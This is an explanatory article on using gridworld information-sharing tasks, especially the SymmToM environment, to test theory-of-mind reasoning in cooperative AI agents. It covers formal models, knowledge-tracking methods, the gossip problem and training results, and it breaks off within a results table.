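# Information sharing between agents in gridworlds as a test of cooperative reasoning in AI systems

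## What is an information-sharing task in a gridworld?

An information-sharing task is a test for groups of AI agents. Researchers place several agents in a small simulated world, give each one facts that the others lack, and set a goal that no agent can reach using only its own facts. The agents move around and exchange messages. Researchers look at how well the agents share their facts, and try to judge from this how well each one keeps track of what the others know. The setting is often a gridworld, which *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) describes as a rectangular grid on which an agent moves one cell up, down, left or right at a time.

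Take a grid of 5 by 5 cells with three agents on it: red in the bottom left corner, blue in the bottom right corner, green in the middle of the top row. Each holds one digit of a three-digit code, and all three need the whole code. Every turn, each agent moves one cell or stays where it is, and then either broadcasts one digit it knows or keeps silent. A broadcast reaches only agents in the cells directly around the speaker, diagonals included. All agents can see where the others stand. The team earns one point whenever an agent learns a digit that was new to it, so there are six points to win. (Sclar, Neubig and Bisk (2022), in *Symmetric Machine Theory of Mind*, draw a similar scene to introduce SymmToM, an environment in which every agent moves, talks and learns.)

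This example illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. An *agent* is a program that chooses what to do. The *state* is the complete description of the world at one moment, which here consists of the three agents' positions and a record of who knows which digit. An agent "knows" a digit only in the sense that the simulation has delivered it to that agent. If agents may share a cell, there are 25³ = 15,625 arrangements of positions and 2⁶ = 64 possible records, giving one million states. An *action* is what an agent does in a turn, here a move and a message. An *observation* is the part of the state that reaches one agent, here the positions, its own digits and whatever a neighbour has just broadcast. The task has *partial observability* because no agent observes the record of who knows what. The points are the *reward*, and each digit starts as a *private fact*. An *episode* is one run from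 the starting position to the sixth point or a time limit.

The best possible play takes three turns. Red moves two cells right, green moves two cells down, and blue moves one left and one up. Blue is now within range of both others, but red and green are still out of range of each other. All three broadcast their own digits, which earns four points. Then red steps up next to green, the two repeat their digits, and the episode ends.

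### The formal model

Researchers usually write such a task as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the present actions. Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray (2026), in *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control*, define it with seven elements. With messages, a starting point and a time limit added, the tuple becomes

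⟨I, S, A, M, Ω, T, O, R, b₀, H⟩

- I is the set of agents: red, blue and green.
- S is the set of states, a million of them on the example board.
- A is the set of joint moves, one move per agent. With five options each, there are 125.
- M is the set of joint messages. With three digits or silence for each agent, there are 64.
- Ω is the set of joint observations, one observation per agent.
- T(s′ | s, a, m) is the probability that moves a and messages m turn state s into state s′.
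- O(o | s′, a, m) is the probability that the agents then receive the joint observation o.
- R(s, a, m) is the reward, which the whole team shares.
- b₀ gives the probability of each starting state.
- H is the horizon, the number of turns in an episode.

Each agent i follows a policy πᵢ, a rule that maps its own history of observations to a move and a message. The team's problem is to find the set of policies with the highest expected total reward, E[R(s₁, a₁, m₁) + … + R(s_H, a_H, m_H)]. This is difficult because blue's policy cannot take red's observations as an input, even when they would help.

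There are several ways to add the messages. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, give the agents an alphabet of messages, each with a penalty for sending it, and a null message with no penalty. Liu, You and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*, split every step into a communication action and a control action, and divide the agents' information into common information, which all of them hold, and private information. This division assumes that an agent who shares a fact shares it with everyone, which isn't true when only neighbours can hear. After the second turn on the example board, for instance, two of the three agents know red's digit. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) covers such cases with a link variable for each ordered pair of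 agents, equal to 1 if a message from i reaches j and 0 otherwise. On a grid with a hearing range, the agents' movements determine these links. Al-Husseini and colleagues point out that the usual models of penalized, delayed or noisy communication leave out this dependence on movement.

Agents can also learn without any message. Goldman and Zilberstein describe two robots on a grid where some cells have room for only one robot. A robot standing on such a cell can infer that the other robot is somewhere else.

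A channel that is too generous destroys the puzzle. If talk costs nothing and reveals the full state, Goldman and Zilberstein note, the agents do best by communicating constantly, and the task becomes one that a single planner with a full view could solve. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) makes the same point about any channel that makes all observations public. So designers who want to test reasoning about other agents keep the channel narrow, with one fact per turn, a short range or a price. (Free sharing still has a use, as a test of whether agents share at all.)

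Success also has to depend on the shared facts, and in some well-known problems it barely does. Al-Husseini and colleagues computed the best possible scores for teams that cannot communicate and for a single planner with everyone's information. In a firefighting problem with a five-step horizon, the scores were −7.07 and −6.98, so sharing could barely improve the result and the problem would be a poor test of it. The gap was much larger in a medical evacuation problem with a seven-step horizon, where the scores were 3.27 and 6.62.

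### Why the best message depends on the listener

Suppose a wall permanently separates red and green after the second turn, so that neither is within the other's range. Blue has all three digits and can broadcast one per turn. Broadcasting its own digit is worth nothing, because both neighbours have just heard it. Broadcasting either red's or green's digit is worth one point, because the other neighbour lacks it. In general, the immediate value of broadcasting a fact is the number of agents within range who do not have it yet. Blue cannot look up this number, so it has to estimate it by adding up the probability that each agent in range still lacks the fact.

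Keeping such an estimate is a small part of *theory of mind*, the ability to represent what others know, believe or want and to use this in deciding how to act. Researchers divide theory of mind into orders. Sclar and colleagues start from an agent with no theory of mind, whose policy depends only on its current observation. A zeroth-order agent also remembers what it knows. A first-order agent also estimates what each other agent has in memory. A second-order agent estimates what another agent thinks a third one knows. *Minding Language Models’ (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (2023) numbers the orders the same way for readers of stories, where following Bob's state of mind is first-order and following Bob's idea of Alice's is second-order.

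The walled board involves every order of reasoning. Blue remembers that it already has green's digit (zeroth order). Red heard blue but not green, saw that green was within blue's range, and infers that blue probably has green's digit (first order). Red may also infer that blue thinks green still lacks red's digit (second order). In that case blue may well help green first, so red should wait beside blue for another turn instead of leaving.

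The task tests theory of mind only if good play requires it. Sclar and colleagues therefore require that no zeroth-order policy, one that doesn't consider what other agents know, be optimal. The board without the wall fails this condition because the agents can collect all six points in three turns by walking to the middle and repeating their own digits. The wall forces blue to choose, as would giving each agent more facts.

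Even a task that meets the condition tests only one of several working definitions. In *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, Cuzzolin (2026) criticises researchers for building partial models for years without first agreeing on a formal definition of what they were modelling.

### From Sally and Anne to a watching network

The best-known test of theory of mind comes from child psychology. In the version in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985), a doll named Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is away, another doll, Anne, moves the marble to her own box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for the marble. The right answer is the basket. Sally's belief has to be false because, if Anne had left the marble alone, a child who simply reported its real location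 would also have answered correctly. In the 1985 experiment, 23 of 27 typically developing children passed, compared with 4 of 20 autistic children. According to Leslie (1994), numerous studies have found that children understand the scene at about age four.

In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) adapted the Sally-Anne test to a gridworld. A neural network, ToMnet, watched other agents and predicted what they would do. One part of ToMnet summarised an agent's character from its past episodes, another summarised the current episode so far, and a third combined both summaries with the present state to predict the agent's next moves. The agents saw only the 5 by 5 block of cells around them. Each had to touch a star and then collect its favourite of four coloured objects. There was a 10 per cent chance that the objects would swap places when the agent touched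 the star. An agent that could see the swap changed course, while one that could not see it headed back to where its favourite had been, much as Sally goes back to her basket.

ToMnet received the whole grid as input, including the swaps, so it had to separate its own information from the agent's, and it largely did. For agents absent from its training data, it predicted a change of course after nearby swaps and little change after distant ones. However, it also predicted some reaction to swaps that the agent could not have seen. The same pattern appeared when the training episodes had contained no swaps. Rabinowitz and colleagues conclude that an implicit grasp of false belief can arise just from observing competent agents. A more modest reading also fits these data, since a network that had learned only that agents react to near things and ignore far ones would make similar predictions.

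This design is a limited test of cooperation because ToMnet never moves, never communicates and never lacks information. Rabinowitz and colleagues leave two cases for future work, an observer that knows less and an observer that has to act. Later gridworld tests often kept the system under test as an observer. *Towards A Holistic Landscape of Situated Theory of Mind* (2023) turned episodes into text and asked language models what the agents in them believed. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) built 1,296 pairs of true-belief and false-belief stories on a grid with three rooms. When the experimenter supplies the question, the system does not have to notice that another agent's ignorance matters, decide what to do about it, or face the consequences of a wrong guess. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) makes this distinction by sorting theory-of-mind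 tests according to whether the system only perceives its surroundings and the people in them or also interacts with them.

Tests with a fixed speaker and a fixed listener do involve action, but the rules settle most of what an agent would otherwise need to work out. The speaker always has a fact that the listener needs. Sclar and colleagues describe one common task in which the speaker cannot move and the listener can only react. Neither agent has to judge whom to approach or whether a message would tell the listener anything new. Many of these tasks have only two agents, so no agent has to consider what its partner thinks a third agent knows.

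### Yardsticks, and why the worlds are small

"Four points" means little without a comparison, and three comparisons recur in this research.

A *performance ceiling* is the score of a scripted ideal policy, and researchers express other scores as a percentage of it. On the open board the ceiling is six points in three turns, so a team that scores four points in that time reaches 67 per cent. The ceiling depends on what information the script has. In Dec-Tiger, a standard two-agent problem, with a horizon of ten steps, Al-Husseini and colleagues put the best score of a team that cannot communicate at 15.2 and that of a planner with all the information at 60.5. Measured against the planner, a team that played as well as possible without communicating would score 25 per cent.

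An *oracle* is a comparison agent that is given the information the tested agents must infer, such as the true record of who knows which digit. The gap between its score and theirs measures how much performance they lose by having to infer that information. An oracle still has to learn where to walk and what to say, so its score is not the maximum possible. In many of the settings Sclar and colleagues tried, their oracle did worse than a simple script.

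The *solo baseline* is the score of a single agent that has all the information and abilities divided among the team. Suppose two agents each see half of a maze and solve five mazes in ten. If a single agent with the full map solves nine, dividing the map between two agents lowers the score. If it also solves five, the mazes are hard, and the pair's score isn't evidence of bad communication. The solo baseline isn't useful for tasks like the three-digit code, because an agent that starts with every fact doesn't need to communicate.

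All of these comparisons are easier to make in a small world. Rabinowitz and colleagues chose gridworlds because they are simple and easy to control. For example, they could lengthen an agent's path by a few cells so that a swap fell just outside its view. Episodes also take little compute, and for their simplest experiment they sampled 1,000 agents for each population that ToMnet had to learn.

The worlds have to be small mainly so that the best possible play can be known. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) proves that solving a Dec-POMDP with a finite horizon is NEXP-complete for two or more agents, so no algorithm can do it in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Goldman and Zilberstein show that allowing messages does not improve the worst case, because the agents must then also plan when a message is worth sending.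 In Dec-Tiger, for example, each agent has three actions and receives one of two observations per step, and its policy needs an action for every sequence of observations it might have had. Two agents therefore have 9 possible joint rules for the first decision, 81 for the second, 6,561 for the third and about 43 million for the fourth. Al-Husseini and colleagues ran the best exact search method on this problem for a team without communication. It took one second for a horizon of eight steps, six seconds for nine and 271 seconds for ten.

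## How does a world work in which every agent moves, talks and learns?

SymmToM is a gridworld in which every agent can walk, speak, listen and watch. Sclar and colleagues designed it so that no agent merely observes or has a fixed role as speaker or listener. The agents see the whole board but hear only their neighbours, and they earn points by learning facts and passing them on. According to *Code for Symmetric Machine Theory of Mind*, the program modifies OpenAI's Multi-Agent Particle Environment, an older collection of small simulated worlds, so that agents stand on the cells of a grid.

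### The rules

A game has n agents, a grid of w by w cells and c information pieces. Each piece is a number from 1 to c that an agent either has or lacks. The examples below use three agents, A, B and C, on a 6 by 6 grid with six pieces, one of the twelve settings that Sclar and colleagues tried. A starts with pieces 1 and 2, B with 3 and 4, and C with 5 and 6.

Each turn, every agent chooses one element of the set

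{left, right, up, down, stay} × {1, …, c}

which combines a move with a piece to say. With six pieces there are 30 options. An agent cannot leave the board or enter a cell where it would collide with another agent, and it can only say a piece that it currently has. The set contains no option for silence. An agent that tries to say a piece it lacks produces no message, however, so in practice it can keep quiet.

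A message reaches every agent within the hearing range, a square of 2h + 1 by 2h + 1 cells around each agent. In the experiments h was 1, so agents heard only those in the eight cells next to them. All agents speak at the same time, and an agent that hears a new piece of information can repeat it in later turns. Sclar and colleagues call the information an agent starts with *first-hand* and the information it picks up later *second-hand*.

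As with the three-digit code, a state is the agents' positions plus a record of who has what. The example has 42,840 ways to place three agents on different cells and 2¹² = 4,096 possible records, which multiply to about 175 million states.

Every agent can always see where all the others are and where their bases (explained below) are. In the experiments, every agent also knew which pieces each of the others had started with. This public list makes the game easier, and Sclar and colleagues say one could drop it. It doesn't remove the uncertainty, because it goes out of date as soon as two agents talk where a third can't hear them.

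An episode lasts 5w turns, or 30 on the small board, which is long enough for an agent to walk to each edge and back to the centre.

### Points, and why agents forget

Each agent i has its own reward, which is the sum of three parts:

- one point for every new piece that i hears;
- one point for every agent that hears i's message and did not yet have that piece;
- a large bonus, for example (n − 1)c points, when i correctly uses its recharge base.

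When A tells B something new, both gain a point. Each agent collects its own points, so SymmToM is not strictly a Dec-POMDP, in which the whole team shares one reward. An agent gains nothing directly when another agent's score goes up, but the point it earns as the speaker gives it a selfish reason to share. SymmToM therefore can't show whether an agent would pass on a fact when only the listener benefits.

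The recharge base exists to stop the agents from earning all the points too early. Suppose there were no bases and the three agents met in the middle of the board, all within range of one another. Each lacks four pieces, so the team needs twelve transfers, worth 24 points in total. If each agent said its own two pieces, they would complete all the transfers in two turns and have nothing left to earn for the rest of the episode.

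Each agent has its own base, a cell that stays in the same place throughout the episode. An agent that steps onto its base with all c pieces gets the bonus, which is 2 × 6 = 12 points in the example, and loses all its second-hand information. If even one piece is missing, nothing happens. An agent with all six pieces can't learn anything more, and it could earn at most 2 points a turn by staying with the others. So it should head for its base, though a small detour may be worthwhile if it can teach someone on the way.

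After that, A is back to having only pieces 1 and 2. It can earn four points by hearing the other pieces again, and whoever tells it can earn points too, so agents always need to seek information.

Forgetting also makes it harder to keep track of what the other agents know. In a game where knowledge only grows, an agent that has told A about piece 5 can assume from then on that A knows it. In SymmToM, A may have recharged since then and forgotten it. An agent therefore has to judge whether something that was true a few turns ago is still true, a problem Sclar and colleagues call the staleness of information.

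The same rules can support a contest. Sclar and colleagues suggest ending the game when one agent has successfully used its base a set number of times (at least two), then rewarding that agent and penalising the others. Talking would then bring a rival closer to using its base.

### Four conditions for a symmetric test

Sclar and colleagues argue that a world needs at least four properties to test theory of mind in agents that are all alike.

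All agents must have the same set of actions. An agent may be temporarily unable to use some of them because it is at the edge of the board or lacks a piece, but any other agent in its place would face the same limits. If agents have different sets of actions, their roles fix in advance part of what the test is meant to find out, as happens in tests with a fixed speaker and a fixed listener. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* also sorts tests by "symmetricity", but uses the term more loosely, for whether the tested agents share a situation and interact with one another.

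Every agent must have imperfect information. If all knowledge were public, there would be no differences in knowledge to reason about. If even one agent saw everything, it would be in the same position as ToMnet, the observer network of Rabinowitz and colleagues. SymmToM ensures that no agent has full information by requiring 2h + 1 < w, where h is the hearing range and w is the width of the board, so even an agent in the middle can't hear the whole board.

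Agents must also be able to observe something about each other, though not necessarily in every turn. An agent with no evidence about the others could only fall back on what it knew at the start. For second-order reasoning it should ideally catch glimpses of dealings between two other agents as well. Sclar and colleagues contrast SymmToM with ToM2C, a project from about the same time in which agents with equal abilities communicate. There a message goes to one chosen receiver, which makes it hard for a bystander to deduce anything from it. In SymmToM, whoever stands near the speaker hears the message, and whoever stands further off at least sees who was close enough to hear it. (Tests of language models later moved beyond pairs too. Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and Bulling, in *ToM-SSI*, use groups of up to four agents that communicate and move.)

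The last condition is that agents need to seek information, and that doing this well involves reasoning about what others know. The three-digit code without the wall did not meet this condition. Sclar and colleagues argue that SymmToM does, because an agent can't tell when to use its base unless it remembers its own pieces, and it can't tell whom to approach for the pieces it lacks, or which of its own is worth saying, unless it estimates what the others have.

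The argument is plausible, but it isn't a proof. Sclar and colleagues also wrote a script as a simple baseline for trained agents. Each scripted agent walks to the centre and recites the pieces of information it has, one after another, until it has collected them all. Then it goes to its base, comes back and starts again. It remembers its own pieces but doesn't estimate what anyone else has, so its policy is zeroth-order. Sclar and colleagues say the policy isn't necessarily perfect, and it clearly wastes messages, because an agent may recite pieces that everybody around it already has. Nobody has computed the best possible play for SymmToM. Meeting the condition guarantees only that an agent gains something by tracking the others, compared with reciting everything in the middle of the board. How much it gains depends on the size of the grid, the number of pieces and the positions of the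 bases.

### The knowledge matrix

Sclar and colleagues give each agent a table K to store its estimates of who has which pieces of information, with a row for every piece and a column for every agent. In agent C's table, K(i, j) = 1 means C estimates that agent j has piece i. With six pieces and three agents, the table has 18 entries. C's own column is reliable, but its columns for A and B may be wrong.

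K is also the agent's only memory of anything older than the last turn's messages. Each turn, the program updates this table and gives it to the neural network that picks C's actions, along with the current positions, the bases, the moves, any nearby walls, the last turn's messages and the public list of first-hand pieces. The network returns a probability for each move and each message.

The update rule is

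K_new(i, j) = [first(i, j) or learned(i, j) or K_old(i, j)] and not [base(j) and full(j)]

where

- first(i, j) is 1 if j started the episode with piece i;
- learned(i, j) is 1 if, by C's estimate, j has just heard piece i;
- K_old(i, j) is the entry from the turn before;
- base(j) is 1 if j is standing on its base;
- full(j) is 1 if j's column shows all c pieces.

Under this rule, an agent has a piece if it started with it, has just heard it or already had it, unless the agent has just recharged. Read literally, the rule would also delete the agent's first-hand pieces for the turn in which it recharges. Sclar and colleagues' pseudocode for one version of the method avoids this by giving first-hand pieces so much weight that they are always kept.

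The hard part is learned(i, j), which has three sources.

C's own messages are simple. If C says piece 5 while B is in range, B now has piece 5.

When C hears a message, it can update other agents' columns as well as its own. Suppose A says piece 1 while standing between B and C, who are too far apart to hear each other. C hears the message and sees that B is next to A, so C can also mark piece 1 in B's column. In general, learned(i, j) is 1 if some agent said i within range of both C and j, even if C and j are out of range of each other.

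C can see the remaining conversations but can't hear them. It knows who was in range of whom but not which pieces they exchanged, so no rule can fill in these entries with certainty. Sclar and colleagues tried three ways of handling them.

The *conservative* method ignores such conversations. Nothing counts as learned unless C said it or heard it.

The *greedy* method assumes that every unheard speaker said whatever would earn it the most points in that turn. This is whichever of the speaker's own pieces the fewest agents in its range have, according to C's table. C then marks that piece as known to everyone who was in range of the speaker. The guess can be wrong because the speaker may not play well, which is common early in training, or because C's table may already be mistaken about what the speaker's neighbours have.

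The *estimated* method replaces the zeros and ones with numbers between 0 and 1. For each unheard speaker ℓ, a small neural network looks at the columns of ℓ and of the agents within its range, and produces a probability u_ℓ(i) that ℓ said piece i. The probability that j has just heard piece i is then

1 − ∏ (1 − u_ℓ(i))

where the product runs over all speakers in range of j. It is one minus the chance that none of them said it. If two speakers near B each had an even chance of saying piece 1, B would have heard it with probability 1 − ½ × ½ = ¾.

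All agents in SymmToM have the same goal, and they all know this, so the table does not need to represent goals. The table is also limited to first-order theory of mind. C's table covers what A has, but not what A thinks B has. Sclar and colleagues left second-order models to future work, and expected them to need about ten times as many parameters.

### A meeting out of earshot

At the start of the episode, C's table repeats the public list. Then A and B come within range of each other for one turn, and each says one of its own pieces while C watches from the far side of the board. In the table below, each group of three numbers gives C's entries for A, B and C, in that order. The last column assumes that the network behind the estimated method has learned to give the right probabilities.

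| Piece | Before | After, conservative | After, greedy | After, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, ½, 0 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, ½, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | ½, 1, 0 |
| 4 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | ½, 1, 0 |
| 5 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 6 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

Each probability is one half because C has no evidence that favours either of A's pieces. B lacked both, so A would earn one point whichever it said. The two probabilities must therefore be equal, and they must add up to 1 because A said exactly one of the two pieces. The same reasoning applies to B's pieces. The greedy method faces a tie here, which it breaks in the table by taking the lower number. It therefore records as fact a guess that has an even chance of being wrong.

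The conservative table is certain to have two errors, because it leaves out what A and B have each just learned. The greedy table may be entirely right, but it also averages two errors. It depends on two guesses at even odds, and each wrong guess produces two errors, since the table then lists a piece the listener doesn't have and omits the one it does have. If we score the tables by squared error instead, both still average 2, while the estimated table scores exactly 1 because four of its entries are each off by ½.

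The value of one half depends on A choosing at random between equally good messages, which agents that train together may not do. If they had all learned to say the lower number first, C should put 1 for piece 1 and 0 for piece 2, and the greedy table would be exactly right. Sclar and colleagues mention that agents trained together might attach special meanings to certain messages or movements, although they saw no clear sign of this in their own agents. A network that learns its probabilities from play could in principle learn such habits, but a fixed rule can't.

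If A and B stay together for a second turn and play well, each tells the other its remaining piece, and both then have pieces 1 to 4. The greedy table fills in pieces 2 and 4 and is now correct, whatever order A and B used. The conservative table has four errors. The estimated table stores a separate probability for each piece, so it can't record that B had exactly one of pieces 1 and 2 after the first turn. If the method treated the second turn as another even and independent chance, it would give ¾ for each piece, when the right answer is 1.

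These errors matter once C has to act. Suppose A and B separate after one turn, and C then collects pieces 1 and 2 from A and walks over to B. B already has one of the two. C should say either piece and, if that earns nothing, say the other one next turn. The first message succeeds half the time, so B gets its missing piece after 1.5 turns on average. Sclar and colleagues use almost this situation as one of their tests.

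An agent that acted directly on the conservative table would do just as well by B, but would always spend two turns, since it would go on to say the second piece even when the first had earned a point. An agent that acted on the greedy table would say piece 2. If A had in fact told B piece 2, this would earn nothing. The agent would then have both pieces marked as known to B and would walk away, leaving B without piece 1. So the conservative method leads to redundant messages, and the greedy method can lead to facts that never arrive. (The agents in the experiments did not follow their tables mechanically. Training determined what the networks did with them.)

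C could also learn about the past from what happens later. If C says piece 1 to B and earns no point, B must already have had it. If B has met only A, then A must have said piece 1 at their meeting, and B still lacks piece 2. If a fourth agent was standing next to A at the time, C could conclude that this agent heard piece 1 as well. The update rule does not capture these deductions because it only carries old entries forward. Sclar and colleagues leave them to later models.

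Bases make matters worse, because missing entries in C's conservative table can lead to false ones. Suppose A learns pieces 3 and 4 from B out of C's hearing, and then pieces 5 and 6 from C. A now has every piece, so it walks to its base, where it loses all but pieces 1 and 2. C sees A on the base, but C's table never had pieces 3 and 4 in A's column. As a result, full(A) is 0 and the table still shows A with pieces 5 and 6. From this table, C concludes that it has nothing to teach A, although teaching A either of those pieces would earn C a point.

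### The gossip problem

Mathematicians studied a simpler version of this world fifty years earlier. There are n people, and each knows a piece of scandal that none of the others know. Whenever two of them talk on the telephone, they tell each other everything they know. The puzzle is how many calls it takes until everybody knows everything. *A Cure for the Telephone Disease* (Hajnal, Milner and Szemerédi, 1972) credits it to A. Boyd.

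Two people need one call to share all their secrets, and three people need three. Four people need four calls: A calls B, C calls D, A calls C, and B calls D. After the first two calls, each person knows both secrets in their pair. Each of the last two calls connects a member of one pair with a member of the other, so both learn all four secrets. *Gossips and Telephones* (Baker and Shostak, 1972) extends this method to larger groups. In a group of n people, one of four "chief" gossips calls each of the other n − 4 people to collect their secrets. The chiefs then make their four calls, and one chief calls the n − 4 people back to share everything. This takes (n − 4) + 4 + (n − 4) = 2n − 4 calls, so six people need eight.

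No schedule can inform all n people of everything in fewer than 2n − 4 calls. Hajnal and colleagues prove that after n + k − 4 calls, at most k people can know everything. When k = n − 1, this means that after 2n − 5 calls at least one person is still missing something, so another call is needed.

It's tempting to use 2n − 4 as a yardstick for SymmToM, but nearly every assumption behind it fails there.

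Two people on a telephone call share everything they know, while an agent in SymmToM can say only one piece of information per turn. More pieces therefore require more messages in SymmToM, whereas the number of calls doesn't depend on how many secrets each person has. But a SymmToM message reaches everyone in range, while a call reaches only one person. Four agents in a two-by-two block of cells can all hear each other. If each has one piece, they can share everything in one turn with four messages. If each has three pieces, they need three turns and twelve messages, while four people on the telephone would still need four calls. So the bound can be too high or too low, even if calls and messages were comparable units.

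A call carries information both ways, but a message carries it only from the speaker to the listeners. Tijdeman (1971) notes in *On a Telephone Problem* that 2n − 2 letters are enough for n people who write instead of calling. For example, the others can all write to one person, who then writes back to each of them with all the information.

The puzzle also lets anybody call anybody. *Dynamic Gossip* (2015) points out that the minimum number of calls may be higher if some people don't have each other's numbers. In SymmToM, the available connections change every turn as the agents move, and an agent may walk for several turns before it can say anything useful. People in the puzzle never forget, but SymmToM's agents can forget at recharge bases, so there is no point after which they all know everything for good.

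Finally, someone has to plan the schedule. *Epistemic Protocols for Distributed Gossiping* (2016) observes that in the classical work someone outside the group decides who calls whom, and it develops rules by which people can decide for themselves, based on what they know about each other. *When Are Two Gossips the Same?* (Apt, Grossi and van der Hoek, 2018) gives an example called "Hear my secret", in which you call anyone who, as far as you know, has not yet heard your secret. For some kinds of call, researchers have proved that this rule spreads all the secrets and then stops. The rule requires first-order theory of mind, and C could follow something like it with the help of its table K. But in SymmToM, C would need to do more than remember whom it had told, because the listener might have been to its own base since.

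Reaching higher levels of shared knowledge takes more calls. Apt and colleagues cite a protocol that reaches level k in (k + 1)(n − 2) calls among n people. At level 1 everybody knows all the secrets, and at level 2 everybody also knows that everybody knows them. Six people need eight calls to reach level 1 and twelve to reach level 2.

Apt and colleagues also sort calls by whether outsiders notice who is calling whom, only that some call is taking place, or nothing at all. SymmToM seems closest to the first kind, since every agent can see who is within range of whom, but an outsider learns less from seeing a meeting. If A and B exchanged everything they knew, as callers do in Apt and colleagues' game, C would conclude that both now have pieces 1 to 4 and could fill in its table without doubt. In SymmToM, C is left with halves because A and B could each say only one piece, and C couldn't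 hear which.

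## What did agents trained by trial and error learn to do?

Sclar and colleagues trained agents on SymmToM in 2022, and the agents learned to play it only moderately well. In nine of the twelve settings, a script that walks to the centre and recites its pieces of information scored higher than every trained agent that had to work out for itself what the others knew.

The settings varied in the number of agents (three or four), the size of the grid (6 by 6 or 12 by 12) and the number of pieces each agent started with (one, two or three). The agents learned through MADDPG, a reinforcement learning method from 2017. Each agent has one network that chooses its actions and another, the critic, that estimates how much reward will follow. The critic receives the observations and actions of all the agents, but they need it only during training. Afterwards, each agent acts on its own observations.

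Every type of agent trained for 60,000 episodes in each setting. Sclar and colleagues repeated this nine times with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance events in a run. Results varied a lot between runs, and some agents improved and then got worse. Sclar and colleagues therefore kept the best version from each run and tested it over 1,000 episodes, so the scores, if anything, overstate how well the agents usually did.

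### Three agents, a small grid and six pieces

The table shows the setting used as the example above, which is one of twelve. All figures are averages per agent for a 30-turn episode.

| Agent | Points | Useless messages | Failed messages | Wasted moves | False recharges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script | 53 | – | – | – | – |
| Oracle | 48 | 13.3 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| Conservative table | 26 | 9.3 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 5.6 |
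| Greedy table | 26 | 9.5 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 5.8 |
| Estimated table | 20 | 12.7 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| Recurrent | 19 | 16.8 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| No memory | 18 | 12.9 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 3.7 |

The oracle received the true record of who had which piece. The three agents below it each kept a knowledge table, but differed in how they handled conversations they couldn't hear. The recurrent agents had a general-purpose memory instead, and had to learn what to store in it. The agents without memory saw only the current board, the public list of starting pieces and the last turn's messages.

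An agent earns about 20 points in one full round of the game. It gets 4 for hearing the four pieces it lacks, about 4 for passing the same number on to others, and 12 for recharging. The scripted agents therefore got through roughly two and a half rounds, the agents with a conservative or greedy table slightly more than one, and the agents without memory slightly less than one. If nobody had ever recharged, the average would have been about 8 points. So even the agents without memory sometimes used their bases successfully, although they couldn't remember whether they had all six pieces.

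### Why a script beat the oracle

The script followed a plan written in advance, while the oracle had to discover one from reward alone. The recharge bonus is hard to find by accident because an agent must first collect every piece.

More pieces make this harder because they take longer to collect and increase the number of options per turn, from 15 with three pieces to 45 with nine. The results fit this explanation. The oracle beat the script in three of the four settings where each agent started with one piece. The script won the other eight settings, by 92 per cent on average. In the largest setting, with four agents, a 12 by 12 grid and twelve pieces, the script scored 99 and the oracle 33. The other trained agents scored between 14 and 16, less than the 18 points each would have averaged if all four had told one another everything once and never recharged.

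Sclar and colleagues suggest that the oracle may also have had trouble choosing what to say, and the message counts support this. A message counted as useless if everyone in range already had the piece and the speaker had another piece that would have been new to one of them. In the example setting, the oracle sent 13 useless messages per episode, in more than a third of its turns, even though its input showed which piece would have been new.

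### How much did tracking others help?

On average over the twelve settings, the best of the three table methods scored 42 per cent higher than the recurrent agents, but this figure uses whichever method scored highest in each setting. Individually, the greedy table scored about 39 per cent higher than the recurrent agents, the conservative table about 34 per cent higher, and the estimated table about 6 per cent lower (calculated from the published averages). The estimated table represents uncertainty best in theory, but Sclar and colleagues suggest that its extra network made learning harder.

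The gain of 34 to 39 per cent may not all come from theory of mind, because both tables also hold an exact list of the agent's own pieces. This is zeroth-order knowledge, which an agent needs to time its recharge, and the recurrent agents had to learn to remember it. The comparison included no agent whose table covered only itself, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from tracking others and how much from this exact list. Guessing about unheard conversations contributed little, since the conservative table, which ignores them, did almost as well as the greedy one.

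The agents also made different kinds of errors. Across all settings, the recurrent agents sent 64 per cent more useless messages than the oracle and stepped on their bases without all the pieces 41 per cent more often. Agents with a conservative or greedy table were close to the oracle on both measures, but they made about 50 per cent more failed messages, which are attempts to say a piece the agent doesn't have and come out as silence. When in doubt, the recurrent agents tended to repeat themselves, while the agents with tables tended to say nothing. Sclar and colleagues could not tell whether the silences were mistakes or a habit for turns when an agent had nothing worth saying.

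A very low count of failed messages isn't necessarily a good sign. The agents without memory sent only 0.4 failed messages per episode in the example setting, perhaps because they mostly stuck to their starting pieces, which they could read off the public list. A move is wasted when an agent that still lacks pieces walks away from everyone who has different ones. The trained agents differed in wasted moves by less than 15 per cent on average.

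### Tests with one free agent

A total score depends on many skills, so Sclar and colleagues also built small scenes modeled on the Sally-Anne test. They froze or steered every agent except the red one and watched where it went. The table gives the average share of successful trials over nine seeds, with 1,000 trials each.

| Agent | Zeroth order, 6 by 6 | First and second order, 6 by 6 | Second order, 12 by 12 | Probabilistic, 6 by 6 |
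|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0% | 0% | 76% | 71% |
| Conservative table | 0% | 0% | 69% | 47% |
| Greedy table | 0% | 25% | 75% | 29% |
| Estimated table | 23% | 8% | 69% | 45% |
| Recurrent | 0% | 6% | 74% | 70% |
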